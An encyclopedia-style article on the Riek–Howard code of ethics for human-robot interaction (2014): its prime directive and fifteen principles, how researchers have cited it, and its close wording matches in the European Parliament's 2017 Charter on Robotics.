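# The Riek–Howard code of ethics for human-robot interaction: its reception and influence

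## What the code says and why it was written

The Riek–Howard code is a proposed code of ethics for people who work in human-robot interaction (HRI), the field that studies and designs robots for direct contact with people. It has one overall principle, the "prime directive", and fifteen specific principles. The roboticist Laurel Riek and the philosopher Don Howard, both then at the University of Notre Dame, set it out in a ten-page paper, *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession* (2014). They offered it as a draft for the profession to adopt and called it a "preliminary sketch".

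Riek worked as an engineer at the research organisation MITRE for eight years before becoming an academic, according to UC San Diego's profile *Laurel D. Riek*. She now runs a healthcare robotics laboratory at the university. Howard came to robot ethics from the history and philosophy of physics, and the University of Notre Dame's profile *Don Howard* highlights his work on Einstein and Bohr. Riek and Howard presented the code on 4 April 2014, on a panel about robots and social justice at We Robot, an annual conference then in its third year. Michael Froomkin, Ryan Calo and Ian Kerr founded the conference to get lawyers and engineers thinking early about conflicts over robots, according to net.wars' *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026).

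### The gap in oversight

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that reviews research on human participants before it begins. Riek and Howard granted that IRBs give some people in HRI useful guidance. But they argued that even a thorough review does not guarantee that researchers will know all the relevant issues when they start to deploy their technology.

Outside research, there was even less oversight. Riek and Howard wrote that most consumer robots from US industry needed little or no ethical oversight before sale, but they gave no figures or source. If they were right, a company could sell a family a companion robot without anyone having to consider what happens when a child grows attached to it.

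Riek and Howard define their audience broadly. An "HRI practitioner" is anyone who researches, designs, engineers, manages or markets interactive robots, whether in industry, academia or government. They define "robot" more narrowly, as a physical system that can move itself or move objects, so a stock-trading program falls outside the code. The code covers robots with any degree of autonomy and any morphology (bodily form and appearance).

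### Earlier codes and principles

Four undergraduates at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts had already drafted a code for robotics engineers in 2010 as a degree project. They asked students, professors and professionals to comment on the draft, and proposed it to their robotics faculty and honours fraternity, according to *A Code of Ethics For Robotics Engineers* (2010). A conference version by Ingram, Jones and colleagues (2010), *A code of ethics for robotics engineers*, still described the code as in development. Almand explains in *Code of Ethics for Robotics* that the students' first principle was that engineers should take responsibility for what their robots do, because they had found no existing engineering code that included this.

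According to Riek and Howard, Illah Nourbakhsh, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, then used his book *Robot Futures* (2013) to call on his colleagues to develop a code. Accountability was one of his worries. *Bot Like Me*, a review of the book (Horning, 2013), quotes a passage in which he argues that as more people and more software go into a product, its errors become harder to understand and no single person is responsible for them.

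The fullest of these earlier efforts came from Britain. In September 2010 two research councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and its arts and humanities counterpart, brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences. The group drafted five principles, which appeared online in 2011 and which Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) reprinted in *Principles of robotics*:

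- Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
- Humans are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with the law, including privacy law.
- Robots are products, and designers should make them safe and secure.
- Designers should not use a robot's appearance of emotion or intent to exploit vulnerable users.
- It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

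Boden and colleagues addressed all their principles to people, reasoning that robots are tools and cannot bear responsibility. They also said that the principles were not "hard-and-fast laws".

Riek and Howard described their contribution as narrower in subject than earlier work, covering robots in "human social environments", such as homes and care facilities, where machines work close to people, rather than robotics in general. They also described it as broader in audience, reaching beyond research. The students who wrote the Worcester code had already addressed working engineers, so compared with that code, Riek and Howard added only product managers and marketers.

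### Six problem settings

Before stating any principles, Riek and Howard discussed six settings where they thought practitioners needed explicit guidance. They left out science-fiction scenarios because these draw attention away from everyday problems.

Riek and Howard open with the example of therapy robots. Researchers use robots with autistic children, older adults and children with developmental disabilities. These people can become strongly attached to the robots. When the project ends and researchers take the robot away, the loss may cancel the benefit of the therapy or leave the person worse off. Riek and Howard wanted researchers to weigh this risk in advance and have a protocol ready for whatever the person needs afterwards.

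Robots that give physical help to people with disabilities raise related problems. They may bathe someone or lift a patient out of bed, sometimes where the patient has little human company. Riek and Howard suggested switching off video during intimate procedures and setting rules for touch, which human carers learn in training. They left open whether designers should encourage or discourage emotional bonds, noting that some bonding will happen whatever the robot looks like.

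Riek and Howard use the term "robot interrogators" for robots in roles such as sales agent or go-between in a dispute. A patient or guardian can consent to a care robot, but a customer who can get a service only by dealing with a robot has no real choice, and may give away information that the company then uses commercially. Because consent offers little protection in this case, Riek and Howard argued that the burden of managing the risk moves to the practitioner.

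The next setting is the Wizard of Oz study, a research technique in which a hidden person operates a robot that may appear to act by itself. The operator may supply only a few lines of dialogue or may control everything. HRI researchers use the method to study behaviour that robots cannot yet produce alone, but it can easily mislead people. Riek and Howard were especially concerned about "Turing deceptions", in which a person cannot tell whether they are dealing with a machine or a human, or with one human posing as another. Riek and Robert Watson had already explored the problem of trust in video calls and robot telepresence in an article that IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2010) summarised.

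People may feel embarrassed when they learn that a person was operating the robot. They may also form a false idea of what robots can do, and *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (2021) adds that they may lose trust when later robots fall short. Riek and Howard ask anyone using the technique to consider what participants will learn about the operator and when, whether they can opt out, and what happens if the link between operator and robot fails.

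Riek and Howard cited the EPSRC principles for support, saying that these contained a specific provision on Wizard of Oz under which users should always be able to "lift the curtain". This overstates what the British text contains. Boden and colleagues borrow the image from *The Wizard of Oz* to argue that anyone who owns or meets a robot should be able to find out what it really is. Their example is a toy that seems to have needs and desires, and they do not discuss hidden operators.

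For detailed advice, Riek and Howard referred readers to the reporting guidelines for Wizard of Oz studies that Riek had published in 2012. Researchers still use these guidelines. For example, *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) has a table that follows them and even reports the robot's one malfunction. This is evidence of the influence of those earlier, separate guidelines, not the code's influence.

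Appearance is the fifth setting. Riek and Howard observed that nearly all humanlike robots had Asian or Caucasian features "for no discernible reason", that critics had objected to over-feminised robots in Japan, and that mechanical-looking robots tended to be grey, boxy and masculine. Besides the moral argument, they made the practical one that designers who want broad acceptance might do better with other forms, such as expressive everyday objects.

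The last setting is the handoff of control between robot and human, with the self-driving car as the main example. Designers have to decide when the machine should hand over control and how to make the handover easy without a break in control. They also have to stop drivers from relying on the automation so much that they are "asleep at the wheel" when they have to take over. One remedy Riek and Howard proposed was to plan regular periods of human control so that people keep their skills. They found it harder to say whether the human or the control system should decide when a situation calls for moral judgement.

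### The prime directive and the fifteen principles

The prime directive applies to all HRI research, development and marketing. It calls for respect for human persons, including their autonomy and their bodily and mental integrity, and gives them "all rights and protections ordinarily assumed in human-human interactions". A practitioner can therefore ask what a person would be entitled to from a human carer or salesperson, and hold the robot to the same standard. Riek and Howard expected a robot to behave at least as respectfully as a human would, "to the extent feasible". The British group would probably have objected to that sentence, which places an expectation on the "robot actor" as well as on its makers.

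The specific principles fall into four groups. They differ a good deal in how firmly the authors worded them.

| Group | Principle | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | (a) Respect people's emotional needs | "always" |
| | (b) Respect the right to privacy | as far as "reasonable design objectives" allow |
| | (c) Respect human frailty, physical and psychological | "always" |
| Design | (d) Be transparent about how robotic systems are programmed | "maximal, reasonable" transparency is required |
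| | (e) Make robots behave predictably | "desirable" |
| | (f) Use trustworthy design for hardware, software and data processing, on or off the robot | required |
| | (g) Give users real-time indicators of the robot's status | as far as "reasonable design objectives" allow |
| | (h) Provide obvious ways to opt out, such as kill switches | required, as far as "reasonable design objectives" allow |
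| Legal | (i) Obey laws that protect individuals, such as US rules on health privacy and consumer protection | required |
| | (j) Make it possible to reconstruct a robot's decisions for lawsuits and disputes | "must" |
| | (k) Help people give informed consent to the interaction | as far as "reasonable design objectives" allow |
| Social | (l) Use Wizard of Oz judiciously and aim to avoid Turing deceptions | "as possible" |
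| | (m) Consider people's tendency to grow attached to robots and to see them as human | "carefully", during design |
| | (n) Use humanlike form and function only where needed | only for "reasonable design objectives" |
| | (o) Avoid racist, sexist and ableist forms and behaviours | no qualification |

The European Parliament's Charter on Robotics of 2017 contains similar wording, so the exact phrasing matters for tracing the code's influence.

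The principles address some concerns from the six settings more directly than others. Principle (l) deals specifically with Wizard of Oz, and (n) and (o) cover the worries about appearance. But none of the fifteen mentions handoffs of control. The paper's demand for a plan for when a therapy project ends, one of its firmest statements, is reflected only in general terms, through respect for emotional needs and attention to attachment. Both points are spelled out only in the pages before the list.

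### What the code leaves open

Five principles, (b), (g), (h), (k) and (n), depend on "reasonable design objectives", a phrase Riek and Howard do not define. Under the first four, people get privacy, status indicators, an off switch and informed consent only as far as those objectives permit, and in most cases the company that set the objectives will be the first to judge whether they are reasonable. A retailer could say that its sales robot exists to collect information about customers. The prime directive offers an answer, since shoppers would not ordinarily expect a human assistant to record them in secret, but Riek and Howard do not explain how to weigh the directive against design objectives. In (n), the phrase instead restricts designers, who must give a reason for a humanlike form and can cite only reasonable design objectives.

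The code's fifteen principles have no order of priority. Asimov's fictional laws of robotics were ranked, so a robot obeys orders unless obedience would harm someone. Under the Riek–Howard code, the designer of a robot that bathes people has to keep enough of a record to reconstruct its decisions in court (j) and also protect the privacy of the person in the bath (b). Read literally, the code gives the record priority, because (b) is qualified and (j) is not. Riek and Howard probably did not intend this, given their remark about switching off video.

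The code has no complaints procedure and no sanctions. Riek and Howard instead saw endorsement by professional associations as a way to encourage "at least a minimum of attention to ethical issues". They did not name an association or say what one should do about a member who ignored the code.

Riek and Howard set aside the questions of how humans ought to treat robots and how to program ethical judgement into robots. In both cases they wrote that they were avoiding the question "for now", and they expected others to need answers before long.

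### Why the authors wanted practitioners to own the subject

Riek and Howard expected the public and professional ethicists to have a say in HRI ethics, but thought it best for the work to start with practitioners, who are present at every phase of a project and can catch a problem before the robot is finished. They did not want ethics to look like a separate expertise, and especially did not want ethicists to seem to be there to tell engineers what they may and may not do. They also appealed to self-interest, arguing that responsible practice would help the public accept the field's products.

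Howard has continued to make this case. In AI and Faith's *The Good News about Technology Ethics*, he recalls that in the 1970s people in industry and government heard any talk of ethics as a threat. He wants companies to build ethics into everyday work, and contrasts this with "carping philosophers" and consultants who fly in from time to time. His argument plausibly explains how to get engineers to listen, but it is weaker on what happens when following a principle costs a company money. The code doesn't address enforcement, which leaves that question to any association that might adopt it.

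Riek and Howard took the proposal to roboticists soon after the conference. In June 2014 Moon interviewed Riek for the podcast episode *A Code of Ethics for HRI Practitioners with Laurel Riek*, on the robotics site Robohub. In March 2015 Riek and Howard joined Moon and two law professors, Woodrow Hartzog and Ryan Calo, in running a workshop at the field's own conference in Portland, Oregon, to produce a working consensus document for the profession. The organisers openly expected resistance. According to ISPR's *Call* for papers, some technologists were "vehemently opposed" to ethics and policy entering their professional space. The code appeared on the paper repository SSRN in April 2016, where readers have since downloaded it 2,647 times.

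## How researchers have cited and used the code

Researchers have mostly cited the Riek–Howard code as a source on particular ethical problems, such as privacy during intimate care or the gendered appearance of robots. No published study seems to have used the fifteen principles as a checklist, a coding scheme or a set of design requirements. It is hard to say how often researchers cite the code, because SSRN gives no citation count for Riek and Howard's paper and the evidence has to come from individual works. SSRN had recorded 9,879 views of the paper's abstract by July 2026.

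### Promotion by the authors

Riek and Howard were the first to promote the code. In a June 2014 Robohub interview, Riek and Moon discussed why Riek and Howard had drafted it, what it covered and what they planned to do with it. Robohub introduced the episode with questions about dignity, psychological harm and privacy, and about how robot design relates to racism and sexism.

The Open Roboethics initiative, which hosted the website for the March 2015 workshop, published a call for contributions of up to two pages. People could send questions, thought experiments, position statements or ethical stories from their own HRI work, on healthcare, morphology and autonomy. The organisers wanted guidelines for practitioners and policymakers more than ethical rules to program into robots. They listed the Riek–Howard code first among the examples to inspire contributors.

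Many of the topics the organisers suggested overlap with the code, including the race and gender of humanoid robots, patients' dignity and the proper use of the Wizard of Oz technique. Others could have extended it, such as handoffs of control and service workers' loss of jobs to robots, which none of the fifteen principles mentions.

It is not clear who attended besides the five organisers. Riek (2015), in *Robotics Technology in Mental Health Care*, quotes an unnamed participant as saying that people often just want a "robot that can change the oil", meaning one that helps with everyday chores.

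The organisers planned to publish their consensus document on the workshop's website and on Robohub, and considered a special issue of a journal. Riek wrote in 2015 that the document would appear "shortly", but in 2024 the Open Roboethics initiative still listed it as "forthcoming". The initiative offers a short bibliography with the code at the top, and two glossaries, one for law and policy and one for robotics.

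There is no sign that the workshop led any professional association to adopt the code. The call did not propose approaching one, although Riek and Howard had hoped that one would endorse the code.

### Extending the code to health workers

Riek's chapter on mental health care reproduces the prime directive and all fifteen principles. Because she co-wrote the code, this is further promotion rather than independent uptake. But she also widened the code's audience, because her list of HRI practitioners includes mental health professionals and other healthcare workers who want to explore using robots.

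Some principles are hard for these new readers to follow. A therapist who buys a robot can't make its programming transparent or add a kill switch, so she can only look for a product that already has these features. Riek advises professionals to choose a robot's morphology carefully, but she observes that consumers have little choice in how the robots they buy look.

Other principles fit clinicians well. According to Riek, most robots in mental health care at the time were either preprogrammed or fully controlled by an operator. A therapist might therefore be the operator, or "wizard", and the principle on Wizard of Oz would apply to her directly.

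The chapter also includes some evidence on what happens when researchers take a robot away, one of the code's main concerns about therapy. Riek describes a 2014 pilot study by Robinson and colleagues in which 21 people in a rest home and hospital setting spent a short time with Paro, a robot seal. Their blood pressure fell while they had the robot, and their diastolic pressure (the lower of the two readings) rose after the researchers withdrew it. The benefit may simply have worn off, without leaving the participants worse than they started. Riek does not connect the result to the code.

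Separately from the code, Riek also warns that clinicians who adopt robots before rigorous trials risk replacing treatments that work with ones that don't. Whether the robot helps is probably the first ethical question for a health worker, but none of the fifteen principles addresses it directly. She extended the code to a new profession without changing its text, and this gap shows that a code written for people who make and sell robots does not transfer easily to people who treat patients with them.

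### Citations in work on assistive robots

Leaman and La (2017), in *A Comprehensive Review of Smart Wheelchairs*, survey research on power wheelchairs fitted with computers and sensors. They summarise the code in one sentence that closely follows the original paper's abstract. For robots that help with tasks such as bathing, they repeat the suggestion to switch off video monitors during intimate procedures.

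Leaman and La cite the code to acknowledge a problem, but it has no visible effect on their design, which has a spherical camera and two stereo cameras. They also want future wheelchairs to build a profile of each user and to capture and analyse the user's thoughts as a means of control. These features raise privacy questions, such as who can see the profile and when the cameras should be off, but Leaman and La do not use the code to answer them.

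Wullenkord and Eyssel (2020), of Bielefeld University, make much more use of the code in *Societal and Ethical Issues in HRI*, which mainly reviews the previous five years of work on HRI ethics. They cite it on discrimination, which robots can embody through Eurocentric or overly feminine designs, and on the harm that may follow when researchers remove a therapy robot. They also cite it on the problems of intimate care and emotional bonds.

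They then present the code as an ethical framework in its own right and quote three of its principles, on respecting emotional needs, on transparent programming and on avoiding racist, sexist and ableist designs. The researchers, who had no part in writing the code, call the principles "an important guiding framework" for assistance technology that supports human dignity.

Wullenkord and Eyssel misdescribe the code slightly. They title the whole list "Specific Principles of Human Dignity Considerations", which combines two separate headings and applies the dignity label to all fifteen principles instead of just the first three. They also describe the principles as things to consider when designing a robot, although Riek and Howard wanted marketers and managers to follow them too.

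They also do not rely on the code for every topic it covers. On Turing deceptions, they cite Riek and Watson's earlier article instead. On which framework a research team might choose, they cite Weber's comparison of three that are often used in German-speaking countries. One of these is MEESTAR, a model originally developed for elderly care, in which stakeholders evaluate a technology morally and feed the results into its development. Another is the Ethics Canvas, an online tool for recording who a technology affects and what conflicts could arise. Both give a team a shared exercise, whereas the code lists duties and leaves the team to work out how to apply them.

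### Researchers who used other frameworks

Julia Rosén and her colleagues at the University of Skövde did not cite the code in *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field*. They discuss five issues for HRI researchers: simulated emotions in robots, how researchers present robots, the words they use to describe them, data privacy, and the Wizard of Oz technique. These issues clearly overlap with the code, but the overlap is not evidence of influence. Rosén and her colleagues based their discussion on the American Psychological Association's code, European Commission guidance on social science, and the Declaration of Helsinki, which covers medical research.

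Their choice makes sense, since they were writing about research on human participants and these are established rules for it. But Rosén and her colleagues observed that no standardised practice existed for handling the ethics of Wizard of Oz, and they cited only one work by Riek, her 2012 paper on the technique. An experimenter would probably get more from that paper's reporting guidelines than from the code's single, general principle on the subject.

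Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) also left the code out of *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*. They searched four databases for research on social robots in healthcare, education and homes, and narrowed 2,079 records to 43 publications. After discussing the results with experts in the ethics of technology, they settled on 26 topics under eight values, such as privacy, dignity and autonomy. They then built the HRI Value Compass, a web tool that takes researchers through the topics with questions about their own robot.

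Their search terms partly explain the omission. A publication had to include a word such as "healthcare", "patient", "home" or "assist" in its title, abstract or keywords. Riek and Howard's paper has none of the listed words in those places, so the search would have missed it even if the databases held it.

However, Abbo and colleagues also compared their tool with frameworks they chose themselves, including MEESTAR, the Ethics Canvas and a British standard on robot ethics. They did not include the code here either, even though they cite Wullenkord and Eyssel's review, which describes it. This is stronger evidence that the code is not an obvious point of comparison for HRI ethics researchers. Abbo and colleagues also write that the field still has no consensus on its ethical principles, and that researchers often devise their own framework for each application. The 2015 workshop had set out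 to produce a consensus document ten years earlier.

Another recent review, *Ethics in human-robot interaction research* (Jimenez Moreno, Espitia Cubillos and Martinez Baquero, 2025), could easily have missed the 2014 code because it focused on work published since 2020. It recommends five principles for the planning stage of a study: ethics board approval, informed consent, data protection and privacy, deception, and information. It credits these to Wullenkord and Eyssel, although the list is closer to one in the conclusion of *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field*. Readers who start with newer reviews may not come across the code.

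### A reference more than a tool

Works that cite the code tend to raise the same few concerns. Riek's chapter and Wullenkord and Eyssel's review both raise discriminatory appearance, and two reviews by independent authors raise privacy during intimate care. Emotional needs and attachment also come up. The legal principles receive very little attention. Wullenkord and Eyssel mention laws and regulations in passing, but none of these authors discusses the requirement that a robot's decisions be reconstructible for a lawsuit. This may be because most authors who cite the code write about care and assistance rather than liability.

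Several of the points researchers repeat come from the pages before the list of principles. The advice on video monitors and the warning about removing therapy robots are concrete enough that a reader can see at once how to follow them. The principles are more general. For example, a designer can learn from one of them that users should have status indicators, but not what the indicators should show.

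*Applying Ethical Canvas For HRI Applications* (2020) quotes part of the code's prime directive and rates the code as more comprehensive than the Worcester students' code by Ingram and colleagues. It concludes that both codes are useful as an overall ethical framework but offer "limited practical support/guidance" to researchers who have to design robots and run studies with them.

Abbo and colleagues recruited 46 people with HRI experience to try the Value Compass, which turns principles into a working tool, and 20 of them finished. Each participant used it on two fictional scenarios, and the test took 70 minutes on average. On a five-point scale, participants' average agreement was 4.05 that the tool had helped them find values they would otherwise have missed, but only 2.90 that they would use it in their own future studies. Some complained about its length and repetitive questions.

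The Riek–Howard code is much shorter, so it might be easier to fit into a project. But nobody seems to have tested whether designers who read it notice problems they would otherwise have missed.

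## Matching wording in European policy, and the link to IEEE

Several phrases from the Riek–Howard code appear almost word for word in the Charter on Robotics, which the European Parliament attached to a resolution in February 2017. The Charter does not name Riek or Howard, so the only evidence that its drafters borrowed from the code is the shared wording, but that evidence is strong. The evidence that the code influenced Ethically Aligned Design, the guidance from the engineering body IEEE, is much weaker. The general principles in that guidance cover some of the same subjects in different words.

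The resolution, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), is a request to the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. It mainly concerns who should pay when a robot causes damage. The Charter at the end has four parts: an explicitly voluntary code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for the committees that review research, a "licence" for designers and a "licence" for users. The licences are lists of short instructions, most of which begin with "You should". The Charter doesn't require designers or users to sign them, and there is no penalty for ignoring them.

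### Comparing the phrases

All the closest matches are in the two licences.

| Subject | Riek and Howard (2014) | Charter on Robotics (2017) | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy design | "Trustworthy system design principles" for hardware, software and data processing | Same wording, plus "for security purposes" | Designers |
| Off switches | "Obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", to the greatest extent "consistent with reasonable design objectives" | Same wording, without "to the greatest extent" | Designers |
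| Transparency | "Maximal, reasonable transparency in the programming of robotic systems" | "Maximal transparency" in "the programming of robotic systems" | Designers |
| Predictability | "Predictability in robotic behavior is desirable" | "Predictability of robotic behaviour", which designers should ensure | Designers |
| Reconstructing decisions | "Decision paths must be re-constructible" for litigation and dispute resolution | "Decision-making steps are amenable to reconstruction and traceability" | Designers |
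| Frailty | Respect for human frailty, "both physical and psychological" | Same wording | Users |
| Emotional needs | "The emotional needs of humans" | Same wording | Users |
| Video during intimate care | "Perhaps, the deactivation of video monitors during intimate procedures" | Same wording, with "including" instead of "perhaps" | Users |

Two groups working independently could easily both ask for predictable robots, but they are much less likely to both write "obvious opt-out mechanisms", add "kill switches" in brackets and then limit the duty by "reasonable design objectives". Neither the Charter nor the code defines that last phrase.

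The Charter's grammar also suggests copying. It says designers "should ensure that maximal transparency is required" in programming, which is odd because a designer can make a system transparent but doesn't decide what is required. The phrase makes sense in Riek and Howard's original, which states as a principle that transparency "is required". Someone appears to have put "You should ensure that" in front of the original sentence without changing the verb.

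The matching suggestion about video monitors is not among the paper's fifteen principles, so the drafters probably used the whole paper, or another document that quoted from it, and not only the list.

The Charter's code of conduct for engineers contains a weaker match. Riek and Howard wrote that human frailty "is always to be respected, both physical and psychological", and the code uses the same formula for human dignity and autonomy. The formula fits frailty better, because people can be physically or psychologically frail, but it's hard to say what "physical dignity" would be.

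The drafters seem to have used other codes in the same way. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, reprinted several of these codes in Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019). One of the British EPSRC principles is that robots are products and should be designed "using processes which assure their safety and security". The designers' licence has the same clause, with "ensure" for "assure". The licence's rule that an engineer "may not deploy a robot without" certain safeguards resembles the first of three laws that Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed in 2009.

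The resolution does not name these sources either, and mentions only "existing ethical practices and codes" as one basis for its ethical framework. The drafters apparently compiled the Charter from several codes and credited none of them, so the lack of credit to Riek and Howard is not evidence against borrowing.

### What the drafters changed

The most important change is that the Charter makes the user responsible for thinking about video monitors and for respecting frailty and emotional needs. Riek and Howard wrote for people who make, study and sell robots, and wanted designers to think about video monitors before a robot reached a patient's bathroom. The Charter doesn't define "user", who could be a nurse, a relative or the patient, and a patient can't switch off a camera unless the designer has provided a way to do it.

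Designers keep some responsibility under the Charter, since their licence includes privacy by design, a duty not to exploit vulnerable users, and an evaluation of psychological risks together with potential users. But a company that sells companion robots to families could still conclude from the Charter that a child's emotional needs are mainly the parents' concern, which would be harder to conclude from the Riek–Howard code.

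The drafters also removed the purpose from the principle on reconstructing decisions. Riek and Howard wanted the record for lawsuits and disputes, which suggests that a designer should keep enough to establish what the robot did and why. Without that purpose, "traceability" could mean anything from a programmer's error log to an explanation for the public. The omission is surprising in a resolution about liability, although other parts make up for it. The resolution calls for investigators to have access to a robot's source code, input data and construction details after an accident, and recommends a "black box" that records everything an advanced robot does, including the logic behind its decisions.

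Some changes made the duties stricter. Riek and Howard called predictability "desirable", while the Charter has designers ensure it. The Charter also drops "reasonable" from the principle on transparency. But it is weaker on off switches. Riek and Howard wanted them to the greatest extent that design objectives allow, while the Charter only requires a switch to be consistent with those objectives.

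The Charter's rule on informed consent is stricter than Riek and Howard's but less practical. Riek and Howard asked practitioners only to facilitate consent as far as design objectives allowed, and doubted that it was feasible at all with robot sales agents. Under the Charter's code of conduct, designers should obtain consent before "any man-machine interaction". Read literally, this would prevent a robot in a shop from greeting a customer who had not already agreed to it. The drafters may have meant research participants, since the code covers research and development, but they did not limit the rule to them.

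The Charter also partly addresses Riek and Howard's complaint that most consumer robots go on sale with little ethical oversight. Under the Charter, designers should get a positive opinion from a research ethics committee before they test a robot in a real environment or involve people in its design. This would bring many commercial projects before a committee if companies followed the voluntary rule. No part of the Charter is addressed to product managers and marketers, whom Riek and Howard had made a point of including.

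The Charter's wording shows no clear influence from the four "social" principles. It has no rules on Wizard of Oz studies, limiting humanlike form, or racist and sexist designs. Under the Charter, designers should make robots "identifiable as robots", which would prevent some Turing deceptions, but the British principles already said that a robot's machine nature should be transparent. The main resolution draws attention to emotional connections between people and robots, especially for children, older people and people with disabilities. Riek and Howard had the same concern, but the wording is different, and the concern is common enough that the members could have reached it on their own.

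### How the wording could have reached the Parliament

The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics and AI in January 2015, chaired by the Luxembourg member Mady Delvaux. The committee also requested a study from the Parliament's technology assessment panel (STOA). According to van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos (2016), in *How will robots change our lives*, the study was meant to give the working group evidence, and the group's debates contributed to Delvaux's draft report.

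That draft, Delvaux's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), is dated 31 May 2016 and already contains every phrase in the table. Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's procedures, lists 926 amendments to the dossier, but the matching phrases remained almost unchanged. According to a summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), the Legal Affairs Committee kept the Charter in the report it sent to the full Parliament in January 2017. Members did add "autonomy and self-determination" to the values in the designers' licence.

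The study, *Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems*, looked ahead to 2050. Cyber-physical systems are networked computers, robots and AI that act on the physical world. Researchers surveyed technical trends, then wrote scenarios to explore people's possible concerns, and finally identified the laws that might need revision. The study's subjects included healthcare and aids for people with disabilities, so its researchers would have had good reason to read Riek and Howard on care robots.

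The European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) dates the study to June 2016, shortly after the date on Delvaux's draft, so the drafters did not use the published version, though they may have seen the work earlier. A policy briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2016) appeared the same month. It covers seven policy areas and ends with a chapter on ethics. It lists codes of conduct among the possible responses and suggests that professional associations might draw them up, which is close to what Riek and Howard had wanted.

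The best clue to the Charter's origin is in the final resolution, which credits STOA's Scientific Foresight Unit with helping to draft the Charter. Someone in or advising that unit may have introduced the code's wording. But Delvaux also wrote that the working group had consulted experts from "very diverse backgrounds" and included their contributions, so the wording could have come from one of them. The National Law Review traces the resolution as a whole to a series of reports by a project called RoboLaw. The drafters could have taken Riek and Howard's words from an intermediate document without reading the original paper.

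The dates leave the question open. Riek and Howard presented their paper in 2014, and Riek reprinted the principles in 2015, but the paper did not appear on SSRN until April 2016, only weeks before the draft.

### The vote and what the Commission did

The Parliament adopted the resolution by a large majority on 16 February 2017, but sources differ on the count. EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* gives 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, while the summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. One of the counts may belong to another vote that day, because members also voted separately on individual paragraphs and parts of the annex.

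Members voted on a long resolution about liability, insurance, jobs and a possible European robotics agency, with the Charter as an annex, so the vote was not an endorsement of the Riek–Howard code. Afterward, Delvaux said she was disappointed that the parties on the right had refused to consider the possible harm to the job market.

Winfield complained in Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017) that most press coverage of the committee's earlier vote had focused on legal "personhood" for robots. He thought the code of ethical conduct was the most important of the report's recommendations. He liked its call for a risk assessment with every robotics funding proposal. He also liked its insistence that humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, which he and his colleagues had considered fundamental when they drafted the British principles.

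Winfield also praised the designers' licence for its call for "maximal transparency", and was even more pleased by its provision on tools to trace and explain a robot's behaviour. "Maximal transparency" closely matches Riek and Howard's wording, but he did not mention them. If the drafters borrowed the phrase, the code reached a prominent roboticist without credit to Riek and Howard, and citation counts could miss influence of this kind.

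The Commission did not have to follow the Parliament's recommendations, but it had to give reasons if it refused. On 16 May 2017 it announced initiatives in response. The National Law Review lists effects on product liability and safety, certification and insurance schemes for autonomous cars, and research funding. None of these involves adopting the Charter's codes or licences.

In The Parliament Magazine's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, one speaker responded to the Parliament's request for a liability law by pointing out that the EU already had legislation on robots, including rules on machinery and general product safety. He wanted an ethical approach based on the EU's treaty and its Charter of Fundamental Rights.

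Ethics remained prominent in EU policy on robotics and AI (de Pagter, 2023). In April 2019, the Commission's expert group on AI published ethics guidelines organised around seven broad requirements, such as human oversight, privacy and accountability. But Winfield's summary of these requirements has none of the phrases that the Charter shares with the Riek–Howard code. The borrowed wording seems to have had its main official use in a voluntary annex that the Commission did not take up.

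### Ethically Aligned Design

A citation of the code in Ethically Aligned Design would be good evidence of influence. A contributor who had worked on both would show one way the code could have influenced the document. Similar subjects alone are very weak evidence, because by 2019 many organisations had published principles on transparency, privacy and accountability.

The second version of Ethically Aligned Design, from December 2017, was a discussion document. Its five general principles were phrased as questions or concerns, such as how to ensure that autonomous and intelligent systems are transparent. The first full edition came out in March 2019 and had eight principles, which Winfield reprinted in short form.

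The 2019 principle on transparency is that the basis of a particular decision "should always be discoverable". Riek and Howard used "transparency" to refer to how people program robots, so the 2019 principle is closer to their principle on reconstructing decisions, though unlike theirs it has no link to lawsuits. The IEEE principle on accountability, that systems should give an "unambiguous rationale" for every decision, overlaps with the same part of the code.

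The two documents differ more on rights. Under the IEEE principle, systems should respect internationally recognised human rights. Riek and Howard's prime directive instead relies on the rights people ordinarily have when they deal with each other, which can cover more everyday behaviour. For example, most people would expect a nurse to speak kindly to someone while lifting them out of bed, but international human rights law barely addresses whether a robot should do the same.

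The resemblance does not extend to emotional attachment. Two of the code's principles deal with emotional needs and attachment, but none of IEEE's eight general principles in the 2019 edition mentions either. The closest is the principle that creators should treat well-being as a "primary success criterion". It could cover a person's distress at losing a companion robot, but it could equally cover income or health. The documents probably differ because the IEEE principles apply to autonomous and intelligent systems generally, while Riek and Howard excluded software without a body.

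In these short forms, the IEEE principles contain no phrase as distinctive as those in the Charter. They also resemble many other lists. The US policy council of the computing society ACM had called for explanations of algorithmic decisions in January 2017, and the union federation UNI Global had demanded transparent AI systems that December. There is no reason to single out the Riek–Howard code as the source.

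Winfield is a link between IEEE and the British principles, which Riek and Howard cited. In 2017 he wrote that he was working with others in the IEEE initiative on a standard for transparency in autonomous systems. Ideas from the British group could therefore have reached both the code and IEEE, which would explain some of the overlap without any influence from the code.

A technical standard can also define testable levels of transparency, which neither set of principles does. Riek and Howard required "maximal, reasonable" transparency, but two engineers could disagree about whether a robot meets that description and have no way to settle it. With defined levels, they could test the robot and compare it with others.

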